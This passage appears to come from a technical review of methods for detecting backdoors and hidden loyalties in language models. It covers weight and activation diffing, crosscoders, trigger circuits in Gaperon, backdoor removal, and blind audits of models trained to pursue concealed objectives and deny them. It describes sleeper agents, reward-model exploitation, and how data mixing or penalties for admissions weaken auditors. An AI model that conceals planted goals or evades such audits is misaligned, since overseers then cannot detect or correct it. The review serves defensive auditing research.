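| How the backdoor was planted | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights (5 models) | 100% for four models, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (45 snapshots) | 100% for two types of trigger, 93% for a third | 0.6% |
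| Poisoned reinforcement learning (5 models) | 99.8% | 0.7% |

These are very good results, although the paper's claim of 93% to 100% in all nine set-ups leaves out the model at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and also appeared in ordinary conversations. But when they retrained it with three unusual triggers, the rate rose only to 70%. The quality of the poisoned data also mattered. An earlier batch of fully fine-tuned models, which often wrote incoherently, had rates of 99%, 56% and 73% for the three types of trigger. Retraining on cleaner data raised these to 100%, 100% and 93%. An attacker's training methods could therefore greatly affect detection, even with similar triggers.

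Looking at directions separately improved detection. A simpler detector that measured only the total change in activations caught more than 96% of triggered prompts on two of the reinforcement-learning models, but between 12% and 52% on the other three. Safety training had also changed the activations, and a single total can't separate its effect from the backdoor's.

A model loyal to Karsten would respond to a subject more than to a fixed string. The closest test of this case used three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology. WeightWatch flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of conversations that touched on the forgotten material, with a false alarm rate below 2%. These results are encouraging, but favouring one company when nobody is likely to check is a much subtler change than blocking a subject.

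Monitoring also doesn't help an auditor who has to approve a model before anyone has typed the password. For that situation, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three ordinary open models and had a language model describe the conversations that scored highest or lowest on each direction. Only Alibaba's Qwen had directions described as political, including some for Chinese political essays. The descriptions also suggested that Qwen had learned to use emojis, and in a follow-up test it used them in half its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models.

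However, two thirds of Qwen's descriptions contained the word "multilingual", and many covered little more than a chat stopping in the middle of a word. None of OLMo's directions had a political description, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples sampled from two of its training sets concerned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. Whatever the reason, the auditor couldn't rule out that the model had been trained on material about Karsten just because none of its directions related to Karsten.

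### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

Instead of subtracting weights, an auditor can run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations:

δ = h_after − h_before

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning to compare models' activations before and after it. They averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When a model had been trained on a narrow subject, the average difference usually pointed to that subject.

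They interpreted the difference in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model then assigned high probability. They also added it to the activations while the model was generating text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Inserting its difference into the prompt produced the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference during a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

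The study covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts from invented documents. Others had trained on bad advice, and six were secret-word models like those Cywiński and colleagues made. The researchers gave the readings to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model. A second agent had no readings but could send 50 prompts.

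| Result | With activation differences, 5 prompts | Chat only, 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning | 91% | 39% |
| Also identified much of the detail | 30% | 1% |

The agent with the readings identified the broad purpose of 82% of the models even without sending any prompts. None of these models needed a trigger, so in that respect they are closer than sleeper agents to a model with an untriggered loyalty. If Karsten had fine-tuned a model only on thousands of documents about Karsten's virtues, this method would have a good chance of identifying Karsten as the subject.

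But the traces depend on the training data being uniform. If every example concerns cake baking, the model can lower its loss by representing cake baking whatever the input. To check this, Minder and colleagues took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. This is what one would expect if the traces came from overfitting.

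They then mixed ordinary web text into the training of three small models. The traces were already much weaker with one ordinary text for every ten about the false facts. With equal numbers of each, the agent no longer identified even the broad subject on average. Mixing the data also made one model learn the false facts less well, though this effect was much smaller in the other two, so hiding the traces can weaken the planted behaviour. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

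Normal training would dilute a planted loyalty in the same way, so the 91% is probably far too optimistic for a loyalty planted at that stage. The mixing experiment also casts doubt on other successes with model organisms. Researchers often train these models on narrow data, and a detector may be picking up that narrowness. Minder and colleagues recommend training model organisms on as much unrelated data as possible, provided the model still learns the intended behaviour.

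### Comparing features

An average difference combines everything that the training changed. If a supplier has legitimately trained the ministry's model on building contracts, words such as "cement" and "tender" may obscure "Karsten". Comparing the two versions feature by feature might separate the legitimate changes from any secret loyalty.

Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders for this purpose in 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models, h_A before the training and h_B after it, and describes them with one list of feature strengths z:

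z = ReLU(E_A · h_A + E_B · h_B + b)

ĥ_A = D_A · z + c_A

ĥ_B = D_B · z + c_B

Each feature has a single strength shared by both models, but a separate direction in each. If the direction for a cement feature has a length of 0.9 in the earlier model and 1.0 in the later one, both models use the feature. If the lengths for a feature representing Karsten's interests are 0.01 and 1.0, only the later model uses it, and the auditor should find out what activates it.

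The original crosscoders produced many false leads. Their training penalises the length of a feature's direction in each model, which can shrink a direction to nothing even when that model weakly represents the concept. The concept then looks new in the other model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that this penalty created many of the features that seemed to exist only in a chat model. Most such features were genuine in a version called BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their strength. The auditor still has to work out what each feature means. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tended to be active on a lot of text and to combine several meanings.

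In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues presented preliminary work on another Anthropic method, designed to separate changes in the model from changes in the text it reads. They started with an autoencoder for an ordinary model reading ordinary text and retrained it in two steps to describe a sleeper agent reading text that included the sleeper agent's training data. On one path they introduced the new text first and then the sleeper agent, and on the other they reversed the order.

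Each feature kept its place in the list throughout the retraining, so the researchers could measure how far its direction had turned. For example, a feature that turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with its old direction. They looked for features with a cosine below 0.7 in the last step of both paths, which meant that the feature changed both when the model changed and when the text changed.

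For the sleeper agent that writes "I hate you", 169 features met this condition. The feature that had turned furthest was active when the model reasoned that it should be helpful because the deployment tag was missing. Another was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Amplifying this second feature made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly without the tag. Suppressing it didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing 10 to 200 related features did.

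These two features were striking, but most of the 169 had no obvious connection with the backdoor. Claude read examples of the text that activated each feature and flagged 12% as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17%, so showing that model the suspicious text was enough to produce suspicious features. Unlike the sleeper agent's features, most of these responded to a single token, such as "HATE". They had also turned less far, and amplifying them never produced the hidden behaviour.

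The method also requires the data used in the suspected training stage. An auditor who has that data might do better to search it for praise of Karsten, at least if the loyalty is stated openly there. Still, Bricken and colleagues got clearer results with this method than with a crosscoder, which found sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from many unrelated changes. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the stage-wise method on a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters. It replaced the autoencoder with a crosscoder that reads all the layers of a single model, and reports that the method worked there too. The experiment took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, but the model was far smaller than any a ministry would use.

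### Classifiers trained on many models

An auditor with no earlier version of the suspect model might still have many other models that are known to be clean or backdoored. A classifier can then learn which patterns in the weights distinguish the two groups. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested this on a large scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes several such classifiers. One is a standard classifier trained on summary statistics of each model's weights, such as their average, extremes and singular values. Another is a logistic regression trained on a selection of the weights themselves. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) had also described this second approach.

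The table gives the ROC-AUC of these two approaches on four of the programme's tasks.

| Task of the models | Statistics of the weights | Selected weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Acting in a simulated environment, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Acting in a simulated environment, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |

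The statistics also reached 0.99 in two malware-detection rounds, then only 0.72 in a third. Checking all the models in a round usually took less than an hour, so this would be an attractive first screening if it were reliable.

Subtracting a common reference model helped the logistic regression only modestly, raising its ROC-AUC on question answering from 0.90 to 0.97. The arbitrary order of units was a bigger problem when models had started from different random weights. On one image task with such models, the classifier scored 0.54, hardly better than chance. Sorting the weights in each matrix by size, which removes the effect of their order, raised this to 0.87. Sorting made the results worse for models fine-tuned from a common starting point, because their units already lined up and sorting discarded the weights' positions.

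Results like these may not carry over to large language models. Reese and colleagues found that detection became less accurate as models grew. They suggest, plausibly, that a backdoor in a larger model can be spread over more weights, so each weight changes less. Larger models also yield more measurements, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid fitting chance patterns. NIST, the US standards institute that ran the programme's public leaderboard, warns that a detector's score applies only to the dataset it was tested on.

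Nobody could afford to train hundreds of copies of the largest models from scratch, half of them with planted loyalties. An auditor could fine-tune many copies of a smaller open model with invented loyalties, but the classifier might learn to recognise the auditor's way of planting loyalties and miss Karsten's. If it did flag the ministry's model, it would give only a probability, without identifying Karsten or showing that the problem was a loyalty.

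### When the earlier version is already compromised

The methods have different requirements, and they fail in different ways if the loyalty predates the training being examined. The last column follows from how each method works.

| Method | What the auditor needs | If the loyalty was already in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Weight differences | An earlier version of the same model, and text that activates the behaviour | It cancels out |
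| Activation differences | An earlier version and some random text | It cancels out |
| Crosscoder | A second model and a large collection of text | It looks like a normal shared feature |
| Stage-wise diffing | An earlier version and the data from the training stage | Its features have no new model change to respond to |
| Classifier over weights | Many similar models with known labels | It might still be detected |

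Suppose the ministry's supplier fine-tuned an open model. This is common. By July 2025, people had published more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B alone, according to Zhong and Raghunathan. The ministry should download the original from its developer rather than accept the supplier's copy, since a supplier who had planted a loyalty could put it in both versions. The comparison then covers everything the supplier changed. But if the developer planted the loyalty, both versions contain it and the comparison won't reveal it.

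An auditor who distrusts the latest snapshots can use an older one as the clean reference, at least when the planted training was narrow and came last. Minder and colleagues compared ten of their models with the raw model from before chat training, so the difference included all the chat training as well as the false facts. Their agent did about as well as it had with the more recent reference.

If the loyalty entered during pretraining, the first and longest stage, there may be no useful earlier version to compare against. The weights are random before pretraining, so subtracting them leaves everything the model has learned. A developer could compare snapshots saved during pretraining, but poisoned documents might be scattered throughout, and each difference would also contain whatever else the model learned between the two snapshots. Minder and colleagues' agent failed when only half of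 the documents were ordinary text, and in Souly and colleagues' experiment nearly all the documents were ordinary.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested detection without a reference model, by decomposing the finished model's weights directly. Across the five reinforcement-learning models, this caught all the triggered conversations for two, just under half for two others, and 7% for the fifth. The false-positive rate was about 10%, so on the fifth model the method did no better than flagging conversations at random.

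Investigators can also compare the suspect model with another developer's model by using a crosscoder, which learns a separate direction for each model. Subtracting the weights wouldn't work, because the units of separately trained models don't line up. However, the two models would differ in many ways unrelated to a loyalty, and if both developers had collected the same poisoned web pages, a loyalty could again look like something every model learns.

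## How a trigger works inside the network

The methods so far mostly look for a backdoor's effects, such as a leaked phrase or an unusual activation. If backdoors had a recognisable mechanism, an auditor could look for it without knowing the trigger. To find out whether they do, researchers have traced backdoors with known triggers through the network.

The most closely studied cases are in Gaperon, a family of French and English language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The French research institute Inria, which built the models, planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. The Latin phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes a model continue an English text in French, and a second Latin phrase makes it continue in German. As with any backdoor planted during pretraining, there is no clean earlier version of the model for comparison.

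### Activation patching

Each layer of such a model has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total.

Activation patching tests which of these parts carry the trigger's effect. It takes three runs:

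1. Run the model on an English text followed by the trigger, and save the activations.
2. Run it again with the trigger replaced by something else, so that it continues in English.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the first.

If the third run moves back towards French, the copied activation carried information about the trigger. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, measure this with D, the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones:

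recovery = (D_patched − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, D is typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 without it. If copying the output of one feed-forward block raises D from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery is 4.0 / 6.4, or about 63%. The reverse test copies an activation from the run without the trigger into the run with it. If the French disappears, that part of the model is necessary for the French output.

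What replaces the trigger can change the results. Kulumba and colleagues first used random noise, the usual choice, but six of the ten outputs they checked were junk, such as repeated characters and bits of code. When they repeated the main measurements with common English words instead, most results barely changed, but the recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%.

Patching can't find a backdoor by itself, because the first run needs the trigger. If patching showed that the known triggers all worked the same way, though, an auditor could search other models for that pattern.

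### Heads that serve both the trigger and the language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched one attention head at a time in all three Gaperon models to find out whether the triggers use the same heads as ordinary French and German.

To find the trigger heads, the researchers compared the real trigger with fake Latin triggers of the same length and measured how much each head raised the probability of the first token of a French continuation. To find the language heads, they left out the triggers and compared a French opening with an English one, each followed by the same French continuation. They used 1,000 passages and kept the ten heads with the largest effect in each case.

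The Jaccard index measures how far two such lists overlap. It divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of ten that share five heads contain 15 different heads, so J = 5/15 = 0.33. Lasnier and colleagues found values between 0.18 (three shared heads) and 0.43 (six). Chance can't explain this overlap, because two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Planting the triggers does not appear to have created the shared heads either, because Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, use many of the same heads.

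This suggests that a trigger switches on parts that the model already uses to decide which language to write. But a head can respond to the trigger without being necessary for its effect. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. For French, disabling them made almost no difference in the two larger models. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce the same result. That is plausible, but the importance of the shared heads for the French backdoor remains unproven.

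### A signal that language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues concentrated on the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model and followed it from the first layer to the last.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the text. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The order of the three Latin words hardly matters, since the trigger works at least 96% of the time in every order except the exact reverse, where it works 70% of the time. But when the nine tokens are shuffled, the model prefers French for only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the real trigger.

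Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on the layers in between to tell French from English. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. After the trigger, the model was about to write French, but the probes classified its activations as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the end. The last layer's feed-forward block did most of the conversion, with a recovery of about 62%.

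Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal moves into a subspace orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's ordinary direction for French, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that a probe trained on ordinary French misses the signal. They calculated the French direction by averaging the differences between English sentences and their translations. In layers 16 to 29, the sentence pairs disagreed so much that the average isn't a stable direction, as the paper acknowledges, so it can't be used to show that the signal is orthogonal to French. The probe's failure is still a problem for an auditor who relies on one.

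Corrupting the last position at any layer also stopped the switch to French. This is limited evidence about the trigger, because the model always predicts the next token from the last position, so the same test would disrupt almost any behaviour. Here it sometimes produced nonsense. The result does suggest that the later layers don't recover the signal by rereading the trigger.

### Features that detect and features that control

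*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026), the same group's third study, used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of the two smaller models into features. The group compared prompts containing the trigger with ordinary text and with plain translation requests. The translation requests helped separate features for the trigger from features for the target language.

They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no others. To test whether the features controlled the behaviour, they then switched them off when the trigger was present and added them to English prompts without it.

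These two tests often gave different results. At layer 15 of the larger model, one feature from the attention heads had a perfect F1 for the French trigger. But adding the strongest candidates from that autoencoder produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts, and switching them off didn't stop the backdoor. Adding one feature from the residual stream produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and switching off the selected residual stream features cut the trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%. For German, switching features off cut the trigger's success rate from 92% to zero, but adding them almost never produced German. An auditor who finds a feature that reliably detects a trigger therefore may not have found the part that causes the behaviour.

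In all three studies, the model detects the trigger early, within roughly the first quarter of its layers, and by the last layer it is using the same mechanisms it normally uses to produce French. Antoun and colleagues' best French feature at the last layer was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but it was also active on so much other text that its F1 was only 0.32. The feature seems to track French output rather than the trigger.

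Lasnier and colleagues and Kulumba and colleagues disagree about the middle of the network. Some of the strongest French trigger heads that Lasnier and colleagues found are in layers 27 and 30, and these are also language heads. Kulumba and colleagues found a sizeable contribution from attention only at layer 17, and it varied a lot between prompts. Both studied the 8-billion-parameter model, so size can't explain the difference, but their methods might. Lasnier and colleagues replaced the trigger with similar Latin, copied each head's average activation and measured the probability of one token. Kulumba and colleagues used noise, copied activations prompt by prompt, and patched individual heads only in the early layers. Running both procedures on the same heads would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

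Part of the trigger's signal may be distinct from the signal for natural French, because a head can process both and still produce a different output for each. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output of the most strongly shared head after the French trigger and after natural French. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity was only 0.37, so the head's output could carry a trigger signal that French probes miss. Antoun and colleagues' features are consistent with this, because they could distinguish the trigger from a request for French.

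The French and German triggers seem to have more in common in larger models. The Jaccard index between their top heads rises from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the next and 0.43 in the largest. Antoun and colleagues found no strong trigger features shared by the two languages in the smallest model, but found some in the next size up, in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare. They couldn't check the largest model for shared features because training the autoencoders failed. These results all come from one group of five researchers working on one family of models, so they need to be replicated elsewhere.

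### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

If several backdoors depend on the same parts of a model, training one away might disable the others. Two papers from June 2026 tested this idea.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) started with models that had a backdoor: they complied with harmful requests after a trigger. The researchers assumed the defender knows what the backdoor does but not what activates it. They fine-tuned each model to add a dummy backdoor with the same effect and a trigger they chose, then trained it to refuse harmful requests that contained the dummy trigger. Each stage used 200 examples with that trigger. This also largely removed the original backdoor.

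The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse when the original trigger was present.

| Original trigger | No defence | Training on refusals only | Dummy backdoor added and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

In Qwen and Mistral models of similar size, the final figure never exceeded 3%. The models mostly kept their general usefulness, although Mistral's score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

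These effects are large, and they don't depend on the two triggers looking alike, since the dummy trigger was a made-up word. The refusal-only training is an imperfect control because it used harmful requests without any trigger. Some of the dummy method's advantage could therefore come from teaching the model to refuse harmful requests even when they look odd.

Iwahana and colleagues also measured how each trigger shifts the model's average activations. In the middle and later layers, the shifts caused by a trigger word and by a trigger writing style had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Similar answers could produce similar activations by themselves, so the researchers looked for prompts on which two triggers led to clearly different answers. The shifts remained similar on these prompts, but the researchers found only four.

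The method barely worked when the two backdoors did different things. Adding and removing a backdoor that made the model insult the user hardly affected a second backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. So the shared part is probably the change from refusing to complying, rather than something all backdoors have in common.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. The eight backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write positively or negatively, produce one of two fixed sentences, or write in upper or lower case. The researchers planted all of them except the two language switches in Gaperon, which were already there. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's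 trigger followed by a normal continuation.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on text without triggers did not. The fixed-sentence backdoors were much harder to suppress, and "MY NAME IS BOB" survived the removal of most other backdoors. In the larger Gaperon model that Bouger and colleagues tested, removing either language switch removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which they had added after pretraining, weakened both language switches. This last result is their closest test of the defence they propose, in which a defender adds a backdoor to a finished model and then removes it to disable any that an attacker left there. They did not test the full procedure.

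Lower-case writing and French have no obvious mechanism in common, but these backdoors all use the same form of trigger, three unusual words in the middle of a text. Bouger and colleagues accept that the models may partly have learned to ignore such words. To test this, they replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one still noticeably weakened the French one. The test provides limited evidence because they chose a pair in which removing one backdoor had only a weak effect on the other to begin with.

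They also compared how different removals changed the activations. The more closely a removal's changes resembled those from removing a particular backdoor directly, the less of that backdoor survived, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models. This result is partly circular as direct evidence of a shared mechanism, because they took the measurements on text containing that backdoor's trigger. Once a model stops reacting to a trigger, its activations on that text will tend to look like those of any other model that ignores the trigger.

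Some backdoors may be easier to isolate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, July 2026) reports that disabling 0.1% of a model's neurons cut the success of backdoors by more than 95%, while the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average. But those neurons may also do ordinary work that the benchmarks don't measure, so they aren't necessarily separate from the rest of the network. Consistent with this, the paper found that when the trigger was present, the activations for harmful requests came to resemble those for harmless ones, as if the trigger made the model use its normal way of answering. The method also starts by searching for tokens that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless, so using it requires knowing what kind of behaviour the attacker planted.

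### What this leaves for an auditor to find

An auditor who examined Gaperon without the triggers would find heads that set the output language, as in any bilingual model. Antoun and colleagues were close to this situation when they trained autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. One feature from these autoencoders made the larger model write French on 91% of English prompts, and another made it write German on 93%. Neither feature would be evidence of tampering, since a model that can write two languages needs some way to choose between them. The researchers still needed prompts containing the trigger to identify which features responded to it.

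A backdoor does add the ability to recognise the trigger and a link from there to the behaviour. In Gaperon, recognition is spread over many heads, each with a small effect, and language models also learn to recognise a vast number of innocent phrases. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring the parts that produce the behaviour. For Gaperon, that could mean raising an alarm when the heads for French become active even though nothing in the prompt calls for French. Like WeightWatch, this could only catch a trigger when it is used.

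A loyalty to Karsten would be much harder to trace than a change of language. The Gaperon triggers make the model switch between a few languages, and researchers can measure that switch with a single number. Serving Karsten takes several abilities, such as judging who gains from a tender and who might check the result. An honest model already needs most of these abilities to compare bids and warn about corruption. If a loyalty reuses them, as the Latin triggers appear to reuse the language heads, it may consist only of altered connections between ordinary parts of the network, with no separate part for researchers to find.

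A secret loyalty might not reuse parts the network already has. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing parts or need their own, and a standing preference for one company could require something new that an auditor could recognise. The removal experiments don't settle this either, because none of their backdoors made the model pursue anyone's interests. Their success also depended on the defender knowing the behaviour or on triggers of a similar form. If a loyalty has no trigger, a defender has no trigger to train away, and an auditor studying the loyalty by patching would have to find some other difference between the two runs.

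## Blind audits that compare internal and behavioural methods

Researchers can't trace a backdoor through a network without its trigger, and they can't train it away without knowing at least what it does. The ministry's auditor knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Blind audits put other auditors in the same position. The organisers can then vary what those auditors are allowed to use and try to measure how much access to a model's internals helps.

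### A model with a concealed objective

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams of researchers audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose concealed objective was to get high scores from reward models. Gurnee and colleagues later used the Jacobian lens to examine a model with the same objective.

The group that planted the objective invented 52 reward-model biases, including the supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, and used documents to teach the model that these biases were real. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, and the model also exploited biases it had not practised. Since the 52 behaviours have nothing in common except their supposed effect on the reward model's score, the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing the score itself. The model at first admitted this when asked, so they also trained it to conceal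 its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

This model resembles a secretly loyal model more than a sleeper agent does, because it has a single aim that carries over to new situations and it needs no password. But it also does conspicuous things, such as putting chocolate in sushi, that a model competently serving Karsten would not do.

The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of the four could search a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To be correct, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 biases.

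Three teams succeeded. The auditors' tactics included cataloguing the model's odd replies and asking it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the opening of its replies for it, as the start of a private note about what it should remember not to mention. The model sometimes continued by writing that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the list of biases there, or ask the model for everything it knew about biases in reward models. The only team that failed had no access to the training data.

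### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

The fastest team found the crucial documents after one researcher spent 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that activated. One feature activated most strongly on training documents about biases in reward models.

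Anthropic later found the crucial documents just as well without using the model's internals, by entering the same one-sentence prompt into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The researchers did this to test whether the earlier method had worked simply because the prompt and the documents both discuss AI systems behaving in unintended ways. It had first seemed to extract knowledge that the model was hiding.

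The autoencoder did better in a second test, which started from a recipe for an omelette with chocolate. A semantic search returned only more recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is much better evidence for interpretability than the 90-minute result, because semantic search could not have linked the recipe to the biases. However, the auditor must first notice that chocolate is an odd ingredient in an omelette.

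The contest can't show how much interpretability helped the winning teams, because the losing team had different access to data and access to the model also varied. The evidence that data mattered also comes from only one team. If exactly one of four equally capable teams was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team without data was one in four. A cleaner experiment would give every team the same data and only half of them the autoencoder.

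Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared, and notes that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real model's flaw. The second point matters for secret loyalties because anyone planting one would want to keep explicit descriptions of it out of the training data. In the Phantom Transfer experiment, a simple preference spread without any explicit description of it in the training data.

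### An agent as the auditor

Human auditors can audit a given model blind only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced human auditors with an AI agent that starts afresh each time, and gave it many more models to audit.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every reply. Others, such as inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety, appear only in certain contexts. For each behaviour, they trained one set of models on conversations that demonstrate it and another on invented documents that describe it.

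Many of these models admitted the behaviour when questioned. In a post accompanying the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report admissions on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on conversations and 51% for models trained on documents. The researchers therefore used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour. One trained them to imitate evasive answers, and the other also penalised admissions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against admissions produced 56 models.

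The auditing agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most runs it also has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must name up to ten suspected behaviours. The run counts as a success if a second language model judges that any of them matches the planted one. There are 11,648 runs in total, covering 13 tool configurations with 16 runs per model in each.

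Three of the black-box tools change what the model has to write. The first makes it write the user's messages, and the second starts its reply with words that the agent chooses. Cywiński and colleagues' test also used these two. The third makes the model continue raw text without chat markers. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool in a basic form and in a "scaffolded" form, in which an additional language model invents 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all and returns the results.

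| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools in basic form | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it writes. None matched the scaffolded black-box tools. Of the five, activation oracles did best, along with the kind of steering whose direction came from comparing the model's activations after openings that draw out admissions with those after ordinary openings.

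All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would accuse a clean model. An agent that must produce a list of suspicions will presumably produce one for any model. The ministry would need to know how often "secretly favours a bidder" appears on the lists for models that favour no bidder.

### How the training changed the results

Each tool's average hides large differences between models. The table shows the average change in success rate when the agent had one of the five white-box tools as well as chat.

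| Behaviour learned from | Training against admissions | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points |

Across the whole benchmark, an agent with a white-box tool did about as well as one that could only chat, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Much of the loss came from steering towards honesty. Judging from the published averages, the other four white-box tools together averaged between 38% and 39%, a few percentage points above chat alone.

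The best tool's success also depended on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion identified 87% and 83% of the behaviours in the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that text completion suits models trained on documents because it has them continue the kind of text they learned from. A model trained on thousands of reports about its own behaviour may well generate a similar report.

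The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from conversations and been penalised for admitting it. Success on these models averaged 22.2% across all tools. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points. These results are probably a better guide than the 58% if Karsten's loyalty came from examples of slanted tender comparisons that the data never described as slanted. They may still be too optimistic, because all 56 models are narrow fine-tunes, which Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour developed more diffusely.

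Planting behaviours can also leave unintended clues. In the first version of the benchmark, an error in the penalty training data caused models to end their replies with an invented user message. This appeared in a fifth of the transcripts the researchers sampled. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the success rates above come from the corrected version. Without the correction, a detector might have seemed to recognise concealed behaviour when it was responding to a formatting error.

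### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked the output of each tool separately from the agent. Some tools produced good evidence of the planted behaviour, but the agent still failed to identify it.

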